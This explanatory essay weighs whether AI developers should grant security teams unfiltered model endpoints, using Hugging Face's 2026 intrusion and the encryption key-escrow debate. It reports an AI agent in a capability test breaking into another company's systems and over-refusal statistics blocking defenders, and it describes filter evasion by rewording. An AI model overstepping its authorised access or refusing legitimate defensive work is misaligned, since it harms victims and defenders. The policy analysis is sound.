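# Risks of granting security tools access to unfiltered AI model endpoints

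## What an unfiltered model endpoint is and who asks for one

Companies that develop large language models mostly sell them as a hosted service. A customer's software sends text to an endpoint, which is a network address on the developer's servers, and receives the model's answer. The developer adds safeguards so that the model does not help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. An unfiltered endpoint gives access to a model with some or all of those safeguards removed. Developers open such endpoints to security teams, automated monitoring systems, authorised attackers and outside testers, whose work looks, from the text alone, much like the work the safeguards are meant to stop. People in AI governance disagree about whether developers should do this and on what terms. The dispute resembles an older one over whether the police should have a built-in way to read encrypted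 messages.

### One request and the safeguards it meets

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found an intruder, an autonomous AI agent, in part of its production systems. The security team asked hosted language models to analyze the log of more than 17,000 events that the agent left, but the requests failed. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and that the providers' safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, published by DeepLearning.AI, identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable.

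A request like that one goes through several checks, the first of which is on the account rather than the text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a stricter setting for accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Under this setting, the model declines most dual-use requests (those that could help either an attacker or a defender), including ones it would fulfil for an ordinary customer. Vetted users get a looser setting through a trusted-access programme, to which OpenAI admitted Hugging Face only after the incident (OpenAI, 2026).

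A safety classifier, which is a separate program, then reads the request. Running a large classifier on every message would cost too much, so developers use a cascade. At OpenAI, a fast classifier decides only whether a message touches biology or cybersecurity, and passes those that do to a slower model, which places the content in a taxonomy of threats. Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe that needs little compute and reads the model's internal activations (the numerical patterns inside it as it works). Suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes that design, reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic, or one request in two thousand. That rate is an average across all users, so it may not hold for a security team responding to a break-in, whose requests are not typical.

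Anthropic's rules show how the analyst's requests can get blocked. Its description of the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Log analysis and incident response are on the benign list. However, the classifier also blocks a band of probably harmless requests, called a "safety margin", so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made this band wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. An analyst who pastes in the log of a real attack has a benign purpose, but the log may contain malware and instructions to hijacked machines, both of which belong to the prohibited category. Hugging Face blames "safety guardrails" without specifying a layer, but the classifier is the most likely cause.

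If the log had got past the classifier, the model could still have refused the request, because refusal training makes the model itself decline certain requests even when no classifier is running. OpenAI measured this on a set of adversarial cybersecurity prompts without the production classifiers. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

A classifier then checks the answer. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI's system monitors the model's activations as it generates text. If they resemble activations that precede harmful content, the system pauses the output to the user, and a separate check then blocks the answer or lets it continue. The analyst would probably have had little trouble with these checks, since a timeline of an intrusion is not dangerous.

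Last, the developer may review stored traffic. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that classifiers that run afterwards can be better than those that run live, because nobody is waiting for them to finish. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may look at it more closely, sometimes with human reviewers, and may restrict or ban it. Much of this depends on data retention, the developer's storage of prompts and answers. Retention also worries the analyst, because the log refers to stolen credentials and a copy of it would now be on another company's servers.

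OpenAI's newest models also run under a different check, which looks for cases where the model itself goes beyond its instructions, for instance by moving data nobody asked it to move. This check can pause or end the conversation.

Hugging Face gave up on the hosted services. It ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. No attacker data left its systems. The company said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, but its workaround amounted to a kind of unfiltered access that no developer had granted. When a model runs on the user's own hardware, there is no account check, developer's classifier or later review, and the only safeguard is whatever refusal training the model's makers gave it.

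### What "unfiltered" can mean

The word suggests a single switch. In practice developers remove different layers for different people, and what remains varies a great deal.

The mildest arrangement removes the classifiers and leaves refusal training intact. Anthropic was already exempting some manually vetted users from its real-time classifiers in 2025. OpenAI sells a similar product, Daybreak Blue, which *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) presents as GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level guardrails. The model itself still refuses some requests, such as attacking a production system to test it. The later system card for Astra states that OpenAI's access programmes neither remove monitoring nor permit the highest-risk categories of help, so "without guardrails" slightly overstates the change. Vetted users are exempt from the block on dual-use work. Anthropic's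 current scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*, is similar but loosens the classifiers by tier. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, among other things.

A second arrangement changes the model itself. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less often in cybersecurity and offers it to a narrower group of users. For the most advanced attack requests, retraining the model has a much larger effect than removing the classifier. On OpenAI's own test, removing the classifier raised completion from 1.5% to 2.0%, while retraining raised it to 95%. OpenAI aimed the training at certain cybersecurity tasks, so it gives no reason to expect the model to refuse less often on other subjects, such as nerve agents. OpenAI also keeps identity checks and monitoring around these models, and *GPT‑6 Cyber*, its November 2026 announcement of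 the newest one, still lists the blocking of high-risk activity among the safeguards.

A helpful-only model is a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. The model itself can't be relied on to block anything, so any limit has to come from outside it, through a classifier that someone has left running, a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), or a contract with the user. Developers keep these versions for research and seldom release them. Anthropic's 2025 report suggests that stealing access to one would help an attacker more than most successful jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards). The company compared a helpful-only model's answers with those that skilled testers had extracted from a guarded model by jailbreaking it. The helpful-only answers scored higher for correct detail on seven of eight questions about chemical weapons, averaging 9.6 against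 6.0 on one of them. The comparison overstates the gap because the testers had a reason to stop once they reached a passing score, but one would still expect the helpful-only model to do better.

A claim that a team "needs unfiltered access" is incomplete unless it names the layer of filtering that blocks the team's work. If a classifier is blocking the team, a model without refusal training gives it nothing it needs and adds considerable danger.

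### Reading, writing and acting

What the team wants the model to do with dangerous material also matters. The model may only have to read the material, such as a log or a piece of malware, and return a summary or a verdict. It may have to write a new, working exploit. Or it may have to use tools to run an attack against a computer.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what the company's models would do at three levels of access. When OpenAI asked for working code to demonstrate a published software flaw, the system at the default level flagged the request or offered a harmless substitute, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. When OpenAI then asked for the exploit to be run against a live target, the trusted-access version declined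 and suggested a safer check, while GPT‑5.5‑Cyber carried out the test.

The hazards differ accordingly. A leaked log summary harms hardly anyone, but anyone who obtains a working exploit can use it. An agent can do damage without any leak or theft, by accessing systems it should not.

This suggests that reading should be treated separately, because all the dangerous text is in the request. A developer could relax the classifier on the request and keep the one on the answer, and an analyst who wants a timeline would still get one. However, an attacker's text can contain instructions meant for the model that reads it, which is called prompt injection. OpenAI puts Astra's resistance to such attacks at 99.79% per query. A successful injection yields a wrong summary if the model has no tools, but a model that can run commands can also act on the attacker's instructions.

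### Who asks

Incident responders, the people who investigate and contain a break-in, mostly need a model to read evidence of the attack. Hugging Face's analysis agents reconstructed a timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys, none of which required writing a new exploit. Responders sometimes also need the model to write an exploit, when the only convincing way to show that a repair works is to try the attack against it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders run into high refusal rates across the leading models.

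Automated monitors only need to read dangerous material. A monitor is a system, often a language model, that reviews activity and flags misuse or misbehaviour. Hugging Face had one that sorted security alerts and first revealed the intrusion. AI developers run their own monitors over customers' conversations and their models' reasoning. A monitor that refuses to read alarming material misses the activity it is meant to catch. It also runs around the clock, with no analyst present to rephrase a blocked request. Some monitors can pause the activity they watch, but doing so does not require them to produce or use anything dangerous.

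Red teams, people authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses, need a model to write and often to act. Anthropic observes that their techniques are high-risk because they imitate malicious activity, and that legitimate work differs in who does it and under what authorisation. A classifier cannot detect either from the text. Some red teams attack the AI safeguards themselves, and they want those safeguards present but open to inspection one at a time. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested the company's defences against biological misuse in 2025, OpenAI supplied helpful-only variants, showed the testers its monitor's reasoning and turned off the system that would have banned their accounts. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

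Evaluators measure what a model can do so that its developer can decide how strong its safeguards should be. They need the model to write and act, preferably inside a sandbox. A model that refuses a task gets the same score of zero as a model that cannot do it. OpenAI therefore runs its hardest cybersecurity tests without production classifiers, on models with reduced refusals, to estimate the model's maximum capability. Other evaluations need fewer safeguards removed. For example, an evaluator measuring how well refusal training works has to switch off the classifiers but leave the training in place.

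### The question and four answers

An exception for any of these groups can be judged by what it gains, what it risks and who bears the risk. The gains are fairly concrete. An exception can cut an investigation from days to hours, help find a flaw before a criminal does, and give a truer measure of a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two routes to harm, one in which a malicious person uses the model and another in which the model takes harmful actions that nobody authorised.

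Whoever holds the exception gets most of the benefit, but a failure can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face has both needed an exception and been harmed by someone else's. Safeguards stopped it from reading its own attack log, and the attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's models running with reduced refusals in one of those capability tests.

Views on this fall roughly into four camps. The first borrows from the cryptographers who oppose exceptional access, a built-in way for an authorised third party to read encrypted data, and argues that access built for trusted people will not stay limited to them. The second holds that defenders and monitors should have a model that does not refuse, since attackers can already get one. The third argues only that safeguards should be removed for testing, because otherwise the test measures the safeguards instead of the model.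 The fourth favours grading access by who is asking and for what purpose, as OpenAI and Anthropic both now do in some form.

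## The case against any exception: the argument from encryption

The case against any unfiltered endpoint starts from objections that cryptographers have raised since the 1990s to giving governments exceptional access to encrypted data. Applying their argument to AI is a separate step. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Governments that wanted exceptional access first proposed key escrow, in which a third party stores a copy of the key for later authorised use. The United States tried this in 1993 with the Clipper chip.

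### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that attached to an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls. As Blaze recounts in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), the US government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed a chip that encrypted calls strongly but gave the government a way in, known as key escrow, and AT&T agreed to use it. Adoption was voluntary, but the government encouraged it by offering to let products with escrow be exported freely. Companies otherwise needed a licence to export encryption, which was classed as a munition. The government also bought the phones. The Department of Justice alone acquired 9,000 of them at about $1,000 each, according to Monteiro's *Security Is Not Enough* (2026), a history and critique of the encryption debate.

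When two Clipper phones connected, they agreed on a session key to encrypt that one call. They also exchanged a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the sending chip's serial number, a checksum (a short code for detecting errors) and a copy of the session key, encrypted with a key unique to that chip. The chip encrypted the whole block with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips. A chip would not decrypt a call until it had received a valid field.

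Two government agencies each held one part of every chip's unique key. An agent with a wiretap order would record the call and the field, use the family key to read the chip's serial number, and send that number to both agencies, which would each return their part. The agent needed both parts to decrypt the session key, which then decrypted the call.

Blaze, who worked in AT&T's research laboratories, got a sample of a related device from the NSA. In a 1994 paper he showed that it did not force users to send a usable field. The receiving chip could not confirm most of the field's contents and relied on the checksum, which was too short. A user could therefore get a chip to accept a field that was useless to a wiretapper, keeping the NSA's strong cipher while denying the government access. The story made the front page of the *New York Times*. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, responded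 that escrow had still met the government's basic design objective.

The flaw Blaze found did not expose anyone's calls. The National Academies' *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018) notes that reviewers found several weaknesses that could interfere with government access to Clipper traffic, but none that weakened the encryption between users. Clipper is therefore good evidence that escrow is hard to build, but we can learn little from it about whether outsiders would steal the keys, because few people bought the phones and there wasn't much to steal.

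The Clipper scheme failed mostly for commercial reasons. Companies expected foreign customers to refuse products whose encryption the US government could unlock. Software was also making encryption almost free, while Clipper needed a special chip. Blaze thinks escrow would have failed even if the mechanism had been sound.

### The argument against exceptional access

Governments then proposed other designs, under names such as "key recovery" and "trusted third-party encryption". In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), Abelson, Anderson and nine other cryptographers and computer scientists argued that the differences between the schemes hardly mattered, because they shared two features. Each had a mechanism, outside the normal process of encryption and decryption, that gave a third party covert access. Each also depended on a highly sensitive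 key, or collection of keys, that someone had to protect for a long time.

Most of the group returned to the subject after the head of the FBI and the British prime minister called for access again. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) sets out three general problems.

"Keys Under Doormats" argues that giving police exceptional access to encrypted messages would force a "U-turn" from best practice. Modern systems use forward secrecy, creating a new key for each conversation and deleting it afterwards. An intruder who breaks in on Tuesday cannot read Monday's messages, because the key no longer exists. Escrow requires someone to keep that key, or another key that can recover it. Keeping a year of old messages readable for the police therefore also exposes them to anyone who steals the retained key. Many systems use the same temporary key to check that a message has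 not been forged or altered, so a third party who holds it can forge messages as well as read them.

The second problem is complexity. Every new feature can interact with others to create a vulnerability, and an access system has many parts. According to the 1997 report, a recovery centre handling a single request would have to confirm who the agent is, check the court order, identify the target and the permitted dates, recover the key, send it securely and keep a record. US rules at the time allowed two hours for this, at any time of day, and more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies might make requests. The 2015 paper adds that secrecy makes such features harder to test. It also reports that when the NSA examined telephone switches built to allow wiretaps, it found security problems in every one submitted.

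Third, exceptional access creates "concentrated targets". Anyone who steals a key that opens everything for the police can do the same. Security engineers normally protect a key that valuable by keeping it offline or splitting it among several holders, but both methods are slow and the police want access quickly. Someone could also bribe or blackmail the people who run the system. Abelson and colleagues cite a Greek case in which unknown intruders used a phone network's wiretapping functions to spy on the government.

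"Keys Under Doormats" suggested that the greatest obstacle to giving governments access to encrypted data might be legal rather than technical. If the United States and Britain can demand access, so can China, and a British developer whose app has Chinese users would have to decide whether to comply. Someone would also have to judge which countries respect the rule of law enough to take part. It is hard to imagine a single escrow agent that both Washington and Beijing would accept, and giving each country its own agent would create more keys that could be stolen.

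The two papers do not argue against all spare keys. The 1997 report accepts that a business may need to recover its own stored files when an employee loses a key. Only a few people would need to do this, they would often know one another, and they would have no reason to hide the recovery from the key's owner. The 2015 paper says that this kind of escrow works tolerably well inside companies but does not scale to the whole world. It objects to access that is universal, fast and secret, and that serves strangers.

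### Proposals for limited access

Supporters of access have accepted much of this. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, then technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, dismissed a global key held by governments as "catastrophically dumb". They proposed six principles, which would allow access only with legal authority and where no less intrusive method would do. Investigators would have to keep up with technology and accept that they will sometimes fail. Governments would not get unfettered access, and an employee of the service provider would take part in every request. Access should not fundamentally change users' trust in the provider, and the public should be able to learn how the system works and how often it is used.

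Levy and Robinson also pointed out that security is a matter of degree. Users already rely on a provider to write sound code and guard its own keys, and a careless or dishonest provider can already harm them. They judged an access system by whether it makes such harm more likely. They also objected to the usual alternative, having the police hack a suspect's device, because governments that rely on hacking have to keep a stock of unrepaired software flaws that criminals can also find.

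Levy and Robinson suggested that a messaging company could silently add a police officer to a conversation. The company usually controls the list of participants, so it could do this and suppress the notification. The messages would stay encrypted between all the participants, including the officer. Levy and Robinson considered this no more intrusive than a traditional telephone tap.

Susan Landau, a professor of cybersecurity policy who co-wrote the 2015 paper, praised the principles but rejected the suggestion. In *Exceptional Access* (Landau, 2018), she argued that the app would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, which is hard to reconcile with preserving their trust. The company would also have to change how participants exchange keys, making the protocol more complex and errors more likely. Unlike the app company, a telephone company that allowed a tap had never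 promised its customers end-to-end encryption.

The *Open Letter to GCHQ* (2019) made a similar argument. Computer Weekly counted 23 civil society organisations, 17 experts, and seven companies and trade associations among its signatories, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp. The letter's best argument is that even if a warrant names one suspect, the company would have to add the ability to hide a participant to the app that everyone uses, so a mistake in that feature could expose everyone. Having an employee approve each request limits how often the police use the feature, but it does not protect users from a flaw in the code.

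Another group of proposals requires the police to have physical possession of the device. *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018) describes a phone that stores a copy of its owner's passcode in a component that can be written to but not ordinarily read. Investigators could retrieve the passcode only after holding the phone for an extended period. The software developer Ray Ozzie proposed CLEAR, also for phones in police custody. The National Academies heard about a design in which unlocking a phone would also freeze it, so the owner would at least find out that it had been unlocked.

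These designs deal with the problem of scale better than any other. A thief who steals the key to one of these systems still has to get hold of each phone, whereas a stolen master key to a messaging service lets the thief read millions of conversations remotely. Supporters add that manufacturers already guard a comparable key, the one they use to sign software updates.

The National Academies' report gives two reasons to doubt that comparison. First, someone who steals an update key still needs considerable skill to write working malicious software, whereas anyone holding a phone, such as a border guard, could use a stolen access key immediately. Second, manufacturers sign updates rarely and with a small staff, but the report estimates that the police might make tens of thousands of unlocking requests a year. That volume could require more people with authority to release codes, which would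 increase the insider risk. The Cato Institute called CLEAR a variant of key escrow with little fundamentally new. That seems right, although requiring physical custody is an improvement on Clipper.

A third approach is meant to make secret use impossible. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (2021) describes a system in which each access leaves an entry in a public log, each entry can target only one device, and a board checks every entry against a warrant. The police could still misuse an individual entry, but they could not carry out mass surveillance without the public seeing the number of entries.

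### How much security, and for what benefit

The National Academies committee concluded that exceptional access necessarily weakens security to some degree, and that its absence necessarily hampers investigations to some degree. The added security risk depends on the design, and the committee found it difficult to quantify. Few of the cryptographers would dispute that exceptional access weakens security. The 2015 paper asked governments for concrete requirements that experts could test, and urged legislators to reject the idea outright if governments did not provide them. The Carnegie Endowment's *Encryption Policy Key Takeaways*, from a working group on the subject, describes two common positions as straw men: that everyone should stop looking for ways to provide access, and that the police cannot protect the public without access to everything.

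The benefits are uncertain too. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, and that all of them might become useless, but that did not happen. Blaze found that US authorities reported 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, met encryption in six, and lost no evidence to it. However, those figures predate late 2014, when Apple, Google and WhatsApp announced that they would turn on strong encryption by default. By 2018, according to the National Academies, investigators had both more data they could read and more they could not, and the data on how encryption affects investigations was incomplete.

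Critics concerned with privacy have also noticed a limit to the security argument. Monteiro observes that cryptographers are now designing "lawful-surveillance protocols", which aim to give governments access without making everyone else less secure. If one of them works, people who oppose exceptional access only on security grounds will have little argument left. Monteiro believes that there must be more to privacy than security, and that objections to government access should reflect this.

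### Apple, Britain and the European Union

Governments have kept asking for access to encrypted data. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI sought court orders to make Apple write software that would remove a protection on locked iPhones, including one a gunman had used in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused, and the courts never settled whether it had to comply, because the FBI got into the phones with help from another company.

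The more recent dispute is over Advanced Data Protection, an Apple feature that encrypts users' online backups so that even Apple cannot read them. According to Monteiro, the British government ordered Apple to disable the feature under a 2016 surveillance law. Apple withdrew it in Britain and challenged the order, and the government tried and failed to keep the case secret. After the US president and other senior officials intervened, news outlets reported that Britain had agreed to drop the order. Apple later said it still could not offer the feature there, and news outlets then reported a second order, limited to British citizens' data.

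The case illustrates the jurisdiction problem described in the 2015 paper. Britain's demand led to a diplomatic dispute with another country, which Britain reportedly tried to resolve with a second order limited to British citizens. To comply, a company would need to know which of its users are British citizens, including those who live abroad. Customers in Britain lost a security feature, whether or not anyone suspected them of a crime.

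The European Union has considered a different method, client-side scanning, in which software on a person's device checks material before encrypting it. A proposed regulation against child sexual abuse, which opponents call "Chat Control", would have made such scanning compulsory. Negotiators had removed that requirement by February 2026, though some critics feared that other provisions could bring it back. Scanning does not involve the encryption key, so the argument about stolen keys does not apply to it directly. Still, many of the same cryptographers had objected when Apple proposed a scanning system, which it later abandoned. Monteiro takes their objection as a sign that they cared about more than security.

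### The same argument applied to AI

Neither paper by Abelson and colleagues discusses AI safeguards, so what follows is an extrapolation of their argument to AI. A developer that puts the same safeguards on every account has no privileged access for anyone to steal. Once it opens an unfiltered endpoint for security teams, it has to protect the credentials, and a criminal who obtains them gets the same access as the security team. If the endpoint serves a helpful-only model, that access could include help with weapons as well as hacking.

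An exception would also add complexity, because the developer would need rules for who qualifies, which classifiers to relax for each group and what happens when an employee leaves. A mistake in any of these rules could give the wrong person access. Incident responders would also want approval within hours during a break-in, much as the police wanted encryption keys within two hours, and a rushed check is easier to fool.

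Access that expires is a rough counterpart to forward secrecy. An endpoint that a developer opens for one test and then shuts down leaves less to steal than one that stays open all year. But an automated monitor runs continuously, so it would need permanent access, the kind the cryptographers trusted least.

Other governments could also ask for helpful-only models like those OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute, and a developer that refuses some of these requests has to decide which states it trusts.

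On the strictest view, a developer should make no exceptions, and a team in Hugging Face's position should run an open-weight model on its own machines. This goes further than the cryptographers' position, since they accepted recovery by a few people inside one company. A developer's own red team looks more like that case than like Clipper, while a trusted-access programme for outside companies in many countries is closer to what they opposed.

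## The case for giving defenders and monitors a model that does not refuse

Hugging Face ended up running an open-weight model on its own machines, as the strictest view recommends. Many professional network defenders concluded from the episode that the hosted models should have done the work instead. Their case depends on how often safeguards block defenders and how much those same safeguards hinder attackers.

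### What Hugging Face asked of the models

The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026. The attacking agent took about 17,600 actions, 44% of them on a single day, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's full report by the IT company noze. The agent had compressed and scrambled its traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, such as passwords and keys, that responders recovered after decoding it. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to work out the encoding, unpack the attack code and build a tool for browsing the record.

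Taking an exploit apart involves more than summarising a log. *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*, by the security company PromptArmor, quotes the engineers as writing that Claude Opus and Fable "refused a large part of that work" because the guardrails treated taking an exploit apart like launching one. A classifier that checks answers might also have blocked the unpacked attack code. Relaxing only the check on incoming text would have been enough to produce a timeline, but perhaps not to unpack the code.

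Hugging Face's disclosure gives no figure for the time it lost. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group of the network company Cisco, says in *The safety penalty* that switching models delayed the response, but Hugging Face stresses the time GLM-5.2 saved. The incident is therefore better evidence that a capable model speeds up an investigation than that the refusals did lasting damage. Hosting open-weight models is also Hugging Face's business, so it could switch more easily than most victims.

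### How the developers responded

OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme, then urged other defenders to apply. Neither company's account mentions an earlier application, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face had sought access before. The investigation was already under way using GLM-5.2 when the two companies' teams made contact.

If Hugging Face had applied for an exception during the break-in, approval might have come too late. Helton (2026), a security researcher, recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Anthropic approved him a few days after he applied. He applied after Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, blocked a question about a configuration feature in the version-control tool Git. Hugging Face published its disclosure only three days after it cut the attacker off. In a post for SANS, a security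 training organisation, Rob T. Lee writes, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Lee co-wrote an industry post-mortem of the incident and tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for it.

Teams can apply before anything goes wrong. But PromptArmor reports that in July Anthropic's programme covered its Opus and Sonnet models and not Fable 5, so even an approved team would have faced the full safeguards on the newer model.

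Anthropic had acknowledged the problem before the break-in. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected to block some benign requests at first and was working on improvements. The wide safety margin on Fable 5's classifier was not entirely Anthropic's decision. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US government had used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 after learning of a jailbreak. The Stack reports that Anthropic re-released the model at the end of June with stronger cybersecurity safeguards. David Sacks, the same administration's former AI adviser, later complained that the guardrails had "impaired defensive security".

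### Attackers, intent and wording

Supporters of an exemption argue that criminals can choose a model that doesn't refuse, so safeguards on hosted models mostly slow down people who follow the rules. Cisco Talos reports that state-sponsored hackers whom developers had banned moved to self-hosted models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers on forums shared ways around the limits on GLM-5.2 and that very basic pretexts were sometimes enough.

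The Hugging Face case is an awkward example of this because the attacker was a group of OpenAI's own models rather than a criminal using a downloaded model.

The argument also assumes that open-weight models are about as good as hosted ones. Cisco Talos thinks they have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If so, defenders can use them too and lose little when a hosted model refuses. If hosted models are still clearly better, refusals hinder defenders more, but they also hinder attackers more, so the safeguards do some good. The best reply is that an exemption would give defenders the better model and leave attackers with the worse one. That works only if attackers can't use the exemption, and the cryptographers' argument gives reason to doubt that they can be kept out.

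A second argument is that a classifier can judge a request only by its text. Anne Neuberger, a cybersecurity expert quoted by the think tank CEPA, says the first steps of exploiting a network and defending it "look exactly the same". A vice president of the threat-detection company ExtraHop describes an example in TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). In a lab exercise, his team asked AI agents to investigate the exploitation of a known Windows flaw. Many of the models refused when the request named the flaw. Most of them completed the same investigation when the team described it as odd behaviour on a network, though one major model refused every version.

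A filter that reacts to vocabulary delays defenders without stopping patient attackers, because a rewording that works for an honest analyst also works for an attacker. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusals block harmless work and miss malicious requests whose purpose is hidden. It proposes judging a request by what the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it would help a defender, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically difficult it is. If filters worked that way, fewer defenders would need an exception.

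### How often models refuse defenders

Most of the evidence on refusals is anecdotal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, measured refusals using prompts from a US competition in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The researchers collected 2,390 single-prompt conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used a program to search the answers for phrases typical of refusals, and also counted evasive or watered-down help as a refusal.

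The program found 291 refusals, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate also varied by task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (tightening a computer's settings) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The last row seems to conflict with what happened at Hugging Face. This is probably because a student's question about searching a log contains little attack vocabulary, whereas Hugging Face submitted the attack itself. The models in the study also date from 2024, so they predate the classifiers Anthropic put on Fable 5.

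Prompts that contained one of eleven words, such as "exploit" or "payload", were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other prompts. The two groups contained different prompts, and those with the listed words may have asked for riskier things, although the paper calls the groups semantically equivalent.

More surprisingly, claiming to be authorised made refusals more likely. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that included a phrase such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the claim and kept the technical request, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the comparison of vocabulary, because the tasks stayed the same. In one case, Llama refused to help write a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network for a "competition try-out", but agreed when the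 request called the event a "challenge". Some people would want a model to be cautious about either version. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a sign of a jailbreak. There is some sense in that, since an attacker can type the same words, so a model would need evidence of authorisation from outside the prompt.

The paper's most striking figure is that models refused half of the prompts that contained attack words and claimed authority. However, the published percentages imply that only about 120 prompts contained an attack word, and about ten of those also claimed authority.

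The overall rate is probably too high as well. Three of the researchers labelled 200 answers by hand and judged 35% of them to be refusals, while the program had counted 50%. That sample must have contained a far higher share of refusals than the full set, so we can't scale 12.2% down by the same proportion. The researchers also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its score in the competition, but they report no result, so we don't know whether refusals made any team's defence worse.

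Even so, a rate of several percent would be far above the 0.05% that Anthropic measured for its classifiers across all traffic. The figures come from different models and safeguards, so they are not directly comparable. But even when the average refusal rate across all customers is low, the small group whose job is to study attacks may be refused often.

### A narrower exemption for monitors

A monitor only has to return a score or a label, so a developer could give it an exemption from refusals that would be of little use to someone who stole its access.

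There is less evidence of safeguards blocking monitors than of safeguards blocking analysts. The closest example is ExtraHop's agents, in a lab exercise. Hugging Face's alert-sorting system read the attack and flagged it. According to noze, the weakness there was that several security tools had picked up signals, but nothing had combined them or raised their priority in time. Campbell and colleagues warn that an automated agent, unlike a person, may fail silently when a model refuses, and report the job as done while the system stays exposed. They are extrapolating from single prompts to agents, but the concern is reasonable, because badly written software may record a refusal as "no threat found".

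A developer could exempt a monitor's account from the classifier on incoming text, supply a model that will read alarming material without refusing, and have the endpoint return only a number from 0 to 100. Each number carries less than seven bits of information. A ten-kilobyte exploit is 80,000 bits, so someone who stole the monitor's credentials would need about 12,000 answers to extract it, even if the model cooperated. A helpful-only model behind such an endpoint is much less dangerous than the same model behind an ordinary one.

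The developer's server has to limit the output to a score. If the customer's software does the trimming instead, a thief can bypass it and read the full answer. People who act on alerts usually want to know the reason for them, but a free-text explanation would again give a thief a way to get unfiltered answers. The developer could keep the ordinary classifier on explanations and return the score even when the classifier blocks the explanation.

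A thief could still use the monitor to learn which attacks it misses, so the developer would want to cap the number of requests and watch for unusual patterns. An attacker's text could also trick the model into giving a low score, but that is true of any monitor.

A team without an exemption can at least treat a refusal as an alert and send the blocked item to a person. But a monitor that processes real attack traffic all day might produce more alerts than anyone can check.

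### Whether a self-hosted model already solves the problem

A developer may reasonably ask why it should risk granting an exception to a team that can run an open-weight model instead. According to TechTarget, the Agentic SOC Alliance, a group of 15 vendors founded in July 2026, has already proposed a design that lets a security team switch models when the first declines a request. Teams may also want several models because each finds different vulnerabilities. In tests by the security company Palo Alto Networks, no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities, and the models' findings overlapped surprisingly little. Nvidia, which sells the chips that many self-hosted models run on, launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open security tools, though Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes it as mostly a lobbying effort.

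For confidential data, self-hosting is better than even a generous exemption, as Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argues about Hugging Face's logs in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*. An exemption on a hosted model can make confidentiality worse. PromptArmor reports that Fable 5 was not eligible for zero data retention and that Anthropic made access conditional on logging and human review. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer whom Claude Code stopped while he was fixing a flaw in his own product complains that applicants to Anthropic's programme must give up zero data retention and supply an identity document. Those terms let the developer check for misuse, but a company whose logs contain customers' data may be unable to accept them.

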